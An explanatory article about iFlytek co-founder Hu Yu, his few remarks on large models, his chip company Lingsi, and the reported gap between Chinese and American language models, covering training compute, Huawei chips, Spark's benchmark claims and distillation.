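# Hu Yu on ChatGPT, Chinese large models and the gap with the United States

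## Who is Hu Yu, and what is the connection with iFlytek's Spark model?

Hu Yu (胡郁, also Max Hu) is a Chinese speech-technology researcher, entrepreneur and investor. He co-founded iFlytek (科大讯飞), a listed company in Hefei that grew out of speech research at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and sells software and devices for speech recognition, translation and teaching. In May 2023 iFlytek launched Spark (星火), its rival to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. Both products run on what the Chinese industry calls a large model (大模型), which is a large neural network, usually a language model, trained on very large amounts of data.

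Hu Yu helped to build iFlytek and led its speech research, but his connection with its Spark model is indirect. He resigned in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared and nineteen months before Spark did, and went on to chair a chip company that works closely with iFlytek. His history makes him an obvious person to ask how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, a question raised by ChatGPT's release. People usually express this gap as the months or years Chinese developers would need to reach the same level.

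### Career at iFlytek

The fullest account of Hu's career is *Dr. Yu HU, PhD*, an undated and rather promotional biography from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where he is an adjunct professor at the Guangzhou campus. Hu earned a doctorate in signal and information processing at the University of Science and Technology of China, where he also supervises doctoral students. He became executive president of iFlytek. His research teams won the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's speaker recognition evaluation five times in a row and took fourteen consecutive first prizes in the Blizzard Challenge, an international text-to-speech contest. HKUST also credits Hu with more than 70 academic papers, 200 patent filings and a leading part in consumer products such as a Chinese speech input method, translation machines and recording pens.

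Hu also had standing in state research. When he lectured at UIC, a college in Zhuhai, three days after the news of his resignation, the college introduced him as chief expert of a key project in the government's National High-tech R&D Programme (better known as 863) and executive director of the national engineering laboratory for speech and language processing (UIC, 2021).

Speech recognition is closely related to the field that produced ChatGPT. Speech recognisers have long contained a language model, a component that scores how likely a string of words is, because many words sound alike and can be told apart only by context. Speech researchers were also among the first to use deep neural networks on an industrial scale. Hu's record is therefore a good reason to take his views on methods seriously, though it doesn't show that he has ever trained a large model himself.

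### The move to Lingsi

iFlytek announced Hu's resignation on 26 September 2021. Yin (2021), in *发布新一期股权激励计划，高管变动加速构建产业生态*, a note for the broker Huaan Securities, summarised the announcement the next day. Hu gave up his seat on the board, his post as vice president, his places on board committees and his positions in iFlytek's subsidiaries. The stated reason was the need to build a more complete industrial ecosystem for AI. A second executive, Chen Tao, left on the same day for the same reason and joined an incubator that iFlytek's own management team controls. Hu had in any case moved away from daily operations earlier: since March 2019 he had chaired a strategy committee for the consumer business and no longer managed that business.

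Yin read the two departures as extending iFlytek's reach rather than breaking with it. Brokers have reasons to present such news favourably, and Yin kept a "buy" rating on the shares, but Hu's destination supports the reading. He became chairman of Lingsi (聆思科技, in English ListenAI), which Yin described as an important chip partner in iFlytek's strategy of combining cloud services, devices and chips. According to China AI Tech News' *AI technology innovation* (2021), an anonymous blog's partial translation of an interview with Hu, he wanted to strengthen the national AI industry through hardware.

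Hu may still own shares in iFlytek, though this is less clear than the end of his posts there. Resigning as a director does not oblige anyone to sell, and Yin gives no figure for his holding. iFlytek published a share incentive plan on the day of the resignation that names three executives as recipients. Hu is not one of them, but such a plan covers only new awards, not shares that a founder already owns.

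The ties between Lingsi and iFlytek are easier to trace. In an undated sales presentation, ListenAI dates its founding to April 2020, when Hu was still a director of iFlytek. It describes itself as a member of iFlytek's ecosystem, formed by combining core staff from iFlytek's former smart-device group with a company called Qiongtian. iFlytek's *财务报表附注* (2022), the notes to its 2021 accounts, lists a Shanghai Qiongtian, probably the same company, among its associates, which are firms it significantly influences but does not control. iFlytek valued the holding at 17.2 million yuan. Lingsi is not listed among the joint ventures and associates, but iFlytek could still hold a small stake, because it also reported 1.3 billion yuan of other equity investments as a single total, without company names.

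### What Lingsi makes

Lingsi designs edge chips, which are small, low-power processors that run AI inside a device instead of in a data centre. Its customers put them into products such as air conditioners, range hoods, washing machines and lamps. A typical chip listens for a wake word, filters out the noise of a fan or a kitchen, cancels the echo of the device's own loudspeaker and recognises a fixed list of spoken commands. The CSK4002, released in October 2019, handles up to 200 commands and draws about two-thirds of a watt. For anything harder, such as an open question or a request for a song, the device can send the speech to iFlytek's cloud, where much larger models can run.

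ListenAI designed these chips around iFlytek's speech algorithms and presents this as their main advantage, because it doesn't have to pay for circuits that only other companies' software would use. Its sales therefore depend on iFlytek's technology. If household devices come to rely on large models in the cloud, they will still need a cheap chip to capture and clean up speech, so ListenAI could gain from the spread of large models without building its own.

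The CSK6 is a newer series that adds vision. SunnyCase (2022), in *【聆思CSK6 视觉AI开发套件试用】人脸识别和 tflite-micro 语音识别推理实验*, tried out a development kit and described the chip as a combination of a general-purpose controller, a signal processor and a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit specialised for neural network arithmetic. Its rated speed is 128 billion operations a second. SunnyCase ran a face recognition program on it from a resource file of about 7 megabytes, and a tiny speech model that correctly recognised the word "yes". These tests are good evidence of the kind of work the chip is for, but the speech test was modest because the program received sound features that SunnyCase had prepared in advance. The review also appeared in Lingsi's own column on a developer site after a promotional giveaway.

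The rated speed appears to be for 8-bit arithmetic. For the CSK4002, which has the same rating, ListenAI lists 256 parallel matrix operations at 8-bit precision and a clock of 250 megahertz. That comes to exactly 128 billion operations a second if each multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two. At 32-bit precision, the parallel operations fall to 16 and the speed to 8 billion operations a second. Eight bits are enough to run a small trained model, but training normally needs more.

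### Hu's financial interests

Zonebourse, an investor-data site, lists Hu as chairman and general manager of Lingsi, vice chairman of a medical device maker, and, since 2018, an independent director of BaishanCloud, which sells cloud services that speed up online content. Two of these firms sell to a market that is growing because of leading language models, though none of the three trains such models.

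His investments are more directly relevant. According to his HKUST biography, Hu has incubated or invested in over 40 technology companies, including prominent Chinese makers of NPUs and of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train large models. The biography doesn't name the companies or give amounts. Chinese GPU makers compete with Nvidia, the American market leader, and profit when Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's chips or decide to avoid them. Hu therefore has a financial interest in saying that China needs its own AI chips or that these are good enough. An admission that they fall short would deserve more weight because it would run against that interest.

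### How a large language model is made

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers building a language model split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and start with pre-training. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Software calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, adjusts all the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this over billions of passages. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, which nobody enters by hand.

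Pre-training produces a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers can build many applications. By itself it only continues text, so a user who types a question may get back a list of similar questions. Tuning with human feedback turns it into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, and engineers train the model to imitate them. Other people then compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)). Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers tend to score highly. OpenAI made the first ChatGPT this way. Developers have since added long rounds of training on problems with checkable answers,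 such as mathematics and programming.

Training is the whole process of setting a model's parameters from data, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both use compute (算力), or processing power. As a rule of thumb, a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training needs roughly 4*N* more per token to work out the adjustments to the parameters, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. OpenAI developed ChatGPT from successors to its 2020 model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It trained GPT-3 on some 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations by this rule. Training today's leading models takes far more.

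The gap between Lingsi's chip and a data-centre chip is clear from that figure. The A100 is a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

| | Lingsi CSK6 | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 128 billion | 312 trillion (16-bit) |
| Memory | 16 megabytes of flash storage on the kit that SunnyCase used | up to 80 gigabytes |
| Time for GPT-3's training on one chip at full speed | about 78,000 years | about 32 years |
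| Share of GPT-3's parameters that fits in memory, at two bytes each | less than 1/20,000 | just under a quarter |

Memory limits inference on the CSK6 more than speed does. A fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 billion operations per token, so the chip could in principle do the arithmetic for about nine tokens a second. But even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, more than 200 times the kit's storage. Hu's company, Lingsi, works at the opposite end of the chip market from the processors needed to compete in large models, and running it gives him no direct experience of training such models.

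Training GPT-3 in about a month would take a thousand A100s working at the 40% or so of full speed that large clusters often achieve. The chips would have to exchange results at every step, so fast memory and fast links between them matter as well as raw speed. A developer using older chips needs more of them for the same job, which means more electricity, more links and more equipment that can fail. Data is also a limit, since adding parameters brings little benefit without more good-quality text to train them on. Tuning requires people who can judge answers in the languages and subjects that users care about.

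iFlytek's own spending gives an idea of the cost. Its board stated in iFlytek's *2024 年度董事会工作报告* (2025), a report on the board's work, that the company had trained Spark on an entirely Chinese computing platform. In April 2026 iFlytek raised about 4 billion yuan by selling new shares to 14 investors, according to a company notice in the China Securities Journal (2026). It assigned 2.4 billion yuan of this to a computing platform, three times the 800 million for Spark's education model and related products. At the end of 2021, the year Hu left, all the computer equipment that iFlytek owned had cost it 836 million yuan.

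## What has Hu Yu said about ChatGPT and large models?

Hu has made no known public comment on ChatGPT and only one that mentions large models, in a November 2023 interview that was mostly about a Ming dynasty philosopher. An interview from 2021 or 2022 gives his view of the AI industry shortly before ChatGPT changed it.

### The interview before ChatGPT

In the older interview, which China AI Tech News translated in part, Hu said the biggest recent change in AI was its move from concept to implementation over the previous two years. He said publicity for pure concepts had cooled since 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, and many companies had found practical uses for the technology. People were increasingly asking how AI would affect life and business, and whether it would become an industry "through hardware or services".

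Hu's move to Lingsi was a bet on hardware. ChatGPT then arrived as a service that ran in data centres, and anyone with a browser could use it without buying a new device. It also brought back publicity, far more than in 2016. Hu was describing the recent past, so his remark isn't a failed prediction, but he made it during a lull that ended soon afterwards.

The date is uncertain. The blog gives 11 October 2021, two weeks after Hu resigned from iFlytek, but its text also mentions a controversy over Google's chatbots and the idea of machines with awakened consciousness. That fits much better with June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA was a large language model, so any opinion Hu gave on the dispute would be his earliest known comment on one. The Chinese original could settle the date and whether he gave an opinion,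 but it has not been found.

### The Guiyang interview

Hu mentioned large models in an interview on the evening of 10 November 2023 in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in south-west China. Wang Qian interviewed him for the local news site Guiyang Net (*专访科大讯飞联合创始人胡郁*, 2023). Hu was in the city for a forum on entrepreneurship and the philosophy of Wang Yangming (1472–1529), which opened the next morning. Wang Yangming taught the "unity of knowing and acting" (知行合一), the idea that people who claim to know what is right but don't do it don't yet really know it. He developed the idea while in exile near Guiyang, and the city now uses his name to promote itself.

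Most of the interview is about this doctrine and iFlytek's history. Hu called the unity of knowing and acting a very important part of the company's business philosophy and said iFlytek had followed it in both research and commerce. Its research was first on making machines speak and then on making them understand speech. Hu said iFlytek put more money into the second problem after learning of work by academic researchers, and was the first to break through in speech recognition, in 2010. He didn't name the academic work, though deep neural networks were entering the field at about that time. On the commercial side, iFlytek sold its technology to partners, built it into devices and made products such as smart earphones.

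Hu's version of the doctrine is looser than Wang Yangming's. He treated knowing as summing up past experience and acting as applying it in new fields, which makes them two stages of a process. He also remarked that knowing is often easy and acting hard, so ideas need repeated testing. Wang Yangming denied that knowing and acting can be separated in this way. Hu's account is a reasonable description of how an engineering company learns, but it would fit almost any company that does its own research.

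Hu brought up large models while discussing how traditional Chinese culture could reach people abroad. He recommended combining technology with culture, and said that large models had brought "a major change" (一个重大的变革). Using Wang Yangming's philosophy as an example, he said developers could turn its ideas and historical stories into an expert system and present them to the world in different countries' languages. He thought this would promote cultural exchange to some extent.

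The remark is short, and Hu chose an example to suit the forum. He didn't explain what the major change was, compare Chinese developers with American ones or name a model. He didn't mention Spark even though it had been on the market for six months and the interview took place 17 days after the date by which iFlytek's chairman had promised a model to match ChatGPT.

Hu came closest to mentioning Spark when he said that iFlytek had moved from "perceptual intelligence" (感知智能) to "cognitive intelligence" (认知智能), which it was applying in education, city management and medicine. Perceptual intelligence covers tasks such as recognising speech or faces, while cognitive intelligence means understanding language, reasoning and using knowledge. Hu may have had older products in mind as well as the large models that a reader in late 2023 could easily think of. iFlytek had used the term "cognitive intelligence"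 for years and was running a state key laboratory in the field well before ChatGPT appeared.

The distinction also matters for judging progress. Speech recognition has a right answer, the words the speaker used, so researchers can score a system by its word error rate. This is (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the system substituted, dropped or wrongly inserted, and *N* is the number of words spoken. Hu's teams built their reputation in contests with agreed measures. An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct version, so it is harder to tell how far one large model is behind another.

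Hu also called for scientists and entrepreneurs to work closely together in what he described as a new round of changes to life and production. He put even more weight on personal qualities: staying focused on the problems one cares about, bringing different views together and thinking while acting. Guiyang Net presented him as a model scientist and entrepreneur. His remarks agree with his account of iFlytek, where academic findings led to investment and then to products, though they are not specific to large models.

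### How an expert system on Wang Yangming could work

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on if-then rules, which programmers wrote after questioning specialists. Hu mentioned expert systems alongside large models, so he probably used the term more loosely, to mean a program that answers questions as a specialist would. He didn't describe a design. Developers now usually build such programs with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant texts and a language model writes an answer from them.

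Editors would first collect Wang Yangming's writings, especially the *Instructions for Practical Living* (传习录), a record of his conversations and letters, along with commentaries and stories from his life. Software would split these texts into short passages. A neural network called an embedding model would then turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

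When a user asks a question, the same network turns it into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of each passage:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The software gives the highest-scoring passages to the language model, with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. A multilingual embedding model places a Spanish question close to a Chinese passage on the same subject, so the language model can answer in Spanish even if nobody has translated the passage.

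Developers could also train the language model further on Wang Yangming's works. That would help it imitate his style but make its answers harder to trace to a source. Every correction to the collection would also require more training, whereas with retrieval editors only have to replace a passage.

Translation would be the hardest part. Wang Yangming's central term *liangzhi* (良知) has appeared in English as "innate knowledge", "conscience" and "pure knowing", which suggest different philosophies. A poor choice would reach readers in dozens of languages at once, so specialists would need to agree on a glossary and test the model's answers. The model might also invent quotations, but software can catch many of these by searching the collection for the quoted words.

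Hu's proposal is therefore practical. A developer could build it on an existing Chinese or American foundation model, even one a year or more behind the leaders, and wouldn't need the compute to train a leading model. Hu could be enthusiastic about it while holding almost any opinion about the gap between China and the United States.

### The gap, chips, data, Spark and the future

| Matter | What Hu has said |
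|---|---|
| The gap between Chinese and American models | No statement found |
| Compute and chips | No statement found on chips for large models; before ChatGPT he spoke of hardware as one possible route for the AI industry |
| Data | Praise for Guiyang's strength in big data; no statement found on training data |
| Spark | No statement found |
| The outlook for Chinese models | No forecast found; he thought large models could help Chinese culture reach other countries |

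Hu's remark about data was advice to the city of Guiyang, in Guizhou, a province that has attracted many large data centres. He told Guiyang Net that the city had a strong big data culture and great potential. He suggested using the technology in language teaching and general education, with Wang Yangming's thought as part of the lessons, and linking culture more closely with tourism. He didn't discuss whether Chinese developers have enough good text to train large models.

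Some blanks in the table are more certain than others. Searches for Hu's name together with ChatGPT, large models, compute, chips and the gap between the two countries led only to the Guiyang interview. No search combined his name with Spark, OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so he may well have commented on those somewhere. Panel discussions and videos are also easy to miss because their contents often never appear in writing.

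Readers can also easily credit Hu with other people's words. Several Chinese names become "Hu Yu" in Latin letters, and his former colleagues cause more confusion. "iFlytek founder" in a headline usually means the chairman, Liu Qingfeng, as in Li's (2023) report on Huawei's chips, *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*. Zhou (2023), in *Dialogue with iFLYTEK Liu Cong*, interviewed Liu Cong, an iFlytek vice president, for Sina Technology. Liu Cong acknowledged a gap in that interview, which was published five days after Hu's.

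### What Lingsi's plans suggest

Lingsi has been much more explicit about large models than its chairman. In July 2026 it raised nearly 500 million yuan, mainly to develop a chip series called Nebula that would run large models inside devices, according to ITBear's *讯飞系造芯，合肥国资近5亿重仓* (2026). Funds belonging to Anhui province and the city of Hefei led the investment. Lingsi planned to release the first Nebula chip at the end of 2026 and had started preliminary work with Lenovo, the carmaker Chery and the appliance makers Haier and Midea. The smart-home industry group CSHIA's *聆思科技完成近5亿元B轮融资，国资领投加速端侧大模型AI推理芯片布局* (2026) describes the plan as a move from chips for perceptual models to chips for cognitive large models. Hu used the same two terms for iFlytek in Guiyang.

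Nebula would be a big step up from the CSK6, Lingsi's chip for recognizing spoken commands. The company's target is more than 100 tokens a second, but neither report gives the size of the model. At 100 tokens a second, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 1.4 trillion operations a second, about 11 times the CSK6's rated speed. Memory is again the greater difficulty. The chip has to read practically all the parameters to produce each token, which is 3.5 gigabytes even when compressed. A hundred tokens a second therefore requires reading 350 gigabytes a second, several times what the memory in an ordinary phone can deliver. Lingsi intends to solve this by stacking memory chips to hold the model close to the processor. These are the company's hopes for a product still in development, and it published them while raising money.

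The argument for such a chip is that a device that doesn't have to contact a data centre can answer faster, work offline and keep private speech on the device. 程 (2026), in *WAIC现场直击*, reported a wider shift of attention from data-centre clusters to computing inside devices at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The headline credits Lingsi with a key advantage in this contest, which makes the article look rather promotional.

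The plan suggests that Hu's company expects large models to spread into household devices, cars and robots, and that he stands to profit if they do. It is much weaker evidence about the gap with the United States. Nebula is for inference, so its success would not show that China can make enough chips for training, and either country could produce small models good enough for a device.

Lingsi also has investors connected to iFlytek. ITBear reports that Liu Qingfeng personally invested more than 100 million yuan in Lingsi in 2021 and that an iFlytek venture fund joined the 2026 round. If Hu does praise or criticise Spark, there is reason to treat his comments with care because he will be discussing his own investors' product. But these investments don't explain why no such comments have been found, and his silence isn't evidence of a hidden opinion.

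## How far behind were Chinese models, and what part did chips and data play?

In 2023, public estimates put Chinese large models between one and three years behind the best American ones. Measurements from late 2026 put the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, three to seven months behind. None of these figures comes from Hu Yu. The gap has probably narrowed, but the 2023 figures are opinions and can't be compared directly with the later ones, which are calculated from test scores.

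### Estimates since ChatGPT

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, first estimated the gap in 张 and 杨's *环球时报专访AI业内人士:发展人工智能,中美各有什么“长短板”*. Six months later, he estimated a shorter gap in Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023). Jiang's *How quickly are China’s ChatGPT-style services catching up with Microsoft-backed OpenAI?* collected other experts' views. In Cao's *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* and South China Morning Post's *China ‘needs to focus on boosting domestic AI sector’*, two iFlytek executives admitted a gap but did not estimate its length.

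Three more recent works compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Date | Who | Gap | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Zhou Hongyi, 360 | About two years | Chinese and American developers |
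| May 2023 | Experts in the South China Morning Post | 18 months to three years | The Chinese industry and ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | Liu Qingfeng, chairman of iFlytek | A "real gap" | Chinese models and GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | Zhou Hongyi, 360 | One to one and a half years | Chinese firms and OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Liu Cong, vice president of iFlytek | "We still have a gap" | Chinese generative AI and the world leaders |
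| September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Six to seven months | Open-weight and closed models, in cybersecurity |
| December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days | The best open-weight model and closed models, on a general index |

Raschka's method is the easiest to follow. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Since the lag grows daily until a stronger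 open-weight model comes out, it depends a good deal on the date of measurement. The lag on the day of release is a steadier measure. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that leading Chinese developers are catching up, though three models are a small sample.

Raschka's lag is how long ago the best American score equalled today's best Chinese score. People who call China "two years behind" often mean how long it will take a Chinese model to reach today's best American score. The two are equal only if the lag stays constant. On 3 December the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody yet knows when a Chinese model will match that.

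A lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If American progress were slower, the same difference in ability would count as a longer lag. Zhou Hongyi said in May 2023 that if GPT-4 scored 100, many Chinese models would score 60 or 70. Converting that gap into months would require knowing how many points a developer gains in a year.

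The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity is about twice Raschka's general one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Strong models soon get nearly full marks on an old test, and early models score close to zero on a new one, so the scores no longer show real differences between models. Open-weight models are also an imperfect proxy for Chinese models, since a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed.

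All the 2026 figures compare publicly available models, and American labs have stronger unreleased ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 pieces of mathematical research by an internal model, as National Business Daily mentioned in an interview with iFlytek's chairman that month. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best models on each side could be longer or shorter than 93 days.

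### Spark's targets and results

iFlytek set public deadlines for Spark, so its progress should be easier to judge than that of the whole industry. When Liu Qingfeng launched it in May 2023, he said it would surpass ChatGPT in Chinese by October, as Jiang reported. In August he admitted that a gap remained. According to Li, he now promised a model by 24 October that would beat ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English, and another to match GPT-4 in the first half of 2024.

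iFlytek released Spark 3.0 on the promised day. Cao reported its claim to have beaten GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in six abilities in Chinese, including reasoning, mathematics and coding. In English, Liu said, the two were about equal on 48 tasks. A vice president, Xu Jiajia, told Global Times that the company had met its target. These results all come from iFlytek, and Caixin's *Iflytek Says Its Upgraded AI Model Outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* (2023) also presents them as the company's own. None of these reports names an outside tester. A developer that chooses the questions and marks the answers can get a good result in good faith that other people's questions would not confirm.

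OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-4, and had been selling access to it since March 2023. Liu spoke of the "real gap" on the day Spark 3.0 launched. Even if iFlytek's claim is correct, Spark had caught up with a product from November 2022, a lag of about 11 months. That is close to the lower end of the estimate Zhou Hongyi gave the month after the launch.

The result was similar at the second deadline. On 27 June 2024, three days before it, Liu presented Spark 4.0 and said that it outperformed GPT-4 Turbo in language comprehension, reasoning, mathematics and answering factual questions, according to Caixin's *Iflytek Challenges OpenAI With New Version* (2024). OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so the lag, again by iFlytek's own account, was between seven and eight months. OpenAI had since released GPT-4o, in May 2024.

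By 2026 iFlytek was aiming to compete with Chinese rivals. Its president, Wu Xiaoru, said in August that its next main model would be in China's first tier for coding and value for money, according to 第一财经's *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型* (2026). This is a much easier goal than matching OpenAI's best model, and probably a more realistic one.

That model, Spark X2.6, came out on 22 October 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 293 billion parameters, of which it uses only 30 billion for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter, a token takes about 60 billion operations instead of nearly 600 billion, though the system still has to keep all the parameters in memory. X2.6 can take in a million tokens at once. In the same week, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many.

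iFlytek describes X2.6 as comparable to leading systems on several benchmarks. Liu added that it does better in real use than its public scores suggest, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026), but nobody outside the company can easily check that. IT之家's *科大讯飞1024开发者节猛攒大招* (2026) reports first place in two coding tests, SWE Pro and SWE Multilingual, without naming the competitors or the tester. iFlytek also released a version with 4 billion parameters for use inside devices. It says this can complete 41.9% of tasks in which a model works as an agent, against 12.8% for the best earlier model of that size. 吕 (2026), in *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息*, points out that the company hasn't explained how it calculates the share.

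### From the Entity List to Ascend

Export controls hit iFlytek earlier than most Chinese developers. In October 2019, while Hu still worked there, the US government put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. In 2022 the United States barred Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful chips to anyone in China. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links between chips. Other Chinese developers could buy the A800 for about a year, but iFlytek could not buy it without a licence. It turned to Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

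Changing chips is difficult because a model's training software has to suit the hardware. Nvidia's customers share programs, developed over many years, for splitting work among chips, moving data and recovering from faults. iFlytek and Huawei had to write much of this themselves. Liu said in August 2023 that companies had until then depended on Nvidia's chips to train large models, and that the problem was basically solved. According to Li, Liu credited three co-chairmen Huawei had sent to help, and said that Huawei's processor had reached the standard of the A100.

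Even if that was true, Huawei was still behind Nvidia, which was already selling the A100's successor, the H100. *NVIDIA AI GPU 對手來了?* (2023), a hardware site's report on Liu's speech, lists the A100 at 624 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 2,000 trillion, 3.2 times as many. Both figures assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Without that shortcut, which training seldom uses, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second, but the ratio between the two chips hardly changes.

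Liu's later figures also cast doubt on the claim about the A100. *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*, an undated report by Jiang that is probably from 2025, quotes him as saying that training on Huawei's Ascend 910B had reached 73% of the A800's efficiency, up from 25% at the end of the previous year. At 25%, a developer needs four times as many chips, or four times as long, to do the same job, compared with about 1.4 times as many chips at 73%. The 25% may apply only to newer and more demanding kinds of training, in which case Liu could have been right about simpler work in 2023. He estimated that using Chinese chips added three months to a model's development.

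In October 2026 he described a delay of nine months rather than three. According to 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026), he said a major version had often taken iFlytek a year to train when others needed three months. The most likely explanation is that the work had changed. Developers had moved on to programming and to agents that work through long tasks, which need much more memory. During training, a chip has to hold intermediate results for an entire text until the software has calculated how to adjust the parameters. The Ascend 910B has less memory than Nvidia's newer chips and reads it more slowly. IT之家 reports that iFlytek's efficiency on very long texts and complex code had been about a fifth of what Nvidia's H200 achieves, and attributes Spark's low profile in those fields to the chip.

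iFlytek says it has now made training on very long texts about four times as efficient by separating long jobs from short ones and giving each a suitable share of the chips. If both figures refer to the same work, that would bring it to roughly 80% of the H200. The company made a similar improvement to inference. A language model stores results for the text it has already read so that it doesn't have to calculate them again, and iFlytek spread this store over four levels of memory. The share of results that the system can reuse rose from 63% to 95.7%, according to 界面, so the share it must recalculate fell from 37% to 4.3%.

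At the launch, Liu acknowledged that Chinese chips were still a generation behind Nvidia's. He told National Business Daily the same day that checking a complex mathematical task might take a month on Nvidia's chips, but might be only 80% complete after half a year on Chinese ones. These admissions are more convincing than his forecast that Chinese chips will catch up within two years, because as iFlytek's chairman he has good reason to praise its suppliers. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit both the quality and the number of chips it can make.

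It is unclear which chips trained X2.6. In April iFlytek had planned to launch its flagship on the newer Ascend 950, but 吕 found that the company didn't disclose which chip it used. An account of the launch in China Education News names only the cluster, a ten-thousand-chip system that iFlytek built with Huawei. iFlytek has also adapted its training software to chips from Cambricon and Hygon. It is no longer the only company training on Chinese hardware, as the delivery company Meituan has also produced a model with more than a trillion parameters that way.

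Spark's difficulties don't all come from chips. iFlytek spent 3.85 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026 and lost 763 million yuan before one-off items. Its largest Chinese rivals can invest far more. Some experts also doubted from the start that hardware was the main obstacle. Bi Qi of China Telecom told 张 and 杨 in May 2023 that an American embargo would cause some difficulty, but the biggest barrier was a shortage of people good enough at fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

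Liu is responding to the shortage of compute by competing in small models. He said in October that iFlytek would not build a very large cloud model, and that Chinese chips are good enough to train models for phones, cars and robots. Lingsi is designing its Nebula chip for the same market.

### Data and distillation

Liu has treated data as part of the problem since ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 he proposed a national platform to collect and share high-quality data for large models, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*. He compared this with the internet text and electronic books that OpenAI had used. Bi Qi worried instead that developers might rely too heavily on Chinese text. Much of modern science is written in English, so a model trained mostly on Chinese would miss a lot of it.

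By October 2026 Liu thought data explained most of the recent progress. He told National Business Daily that there had been no great breakthrough in training methods in the past year. Models had become larger and had more good data to learn from, he said, and they did well in fields where such data was plentiful. So he wanted Chinese companies to collect, clean and manage their own data, "not simply rely on outside data for distillation".

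Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the developer can see the probability *q*(*w*) that the teacher gives to each possible next token *w*, it can train the student to reduce

error = −Σ *q*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the student's own probability and the sum runs over all tokens. The error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely reveal all these probabilities, so others usually collect the teacher's written answers and train on them as ordinary text. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples. But the student tends to copy the teacher's mistakes, and its developer has to wait until the teacher is available, which makes it hard to overtake the leader by this method alone.

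Liu objected only to depending on distillation. China Science Daily reported that iFlytek trained the small version of X2.6 with teacher models, choosing the teacher according to what the small model could already do. If the teachers were iFlytek's own larger models, this method did not make it dependent on anyone else.

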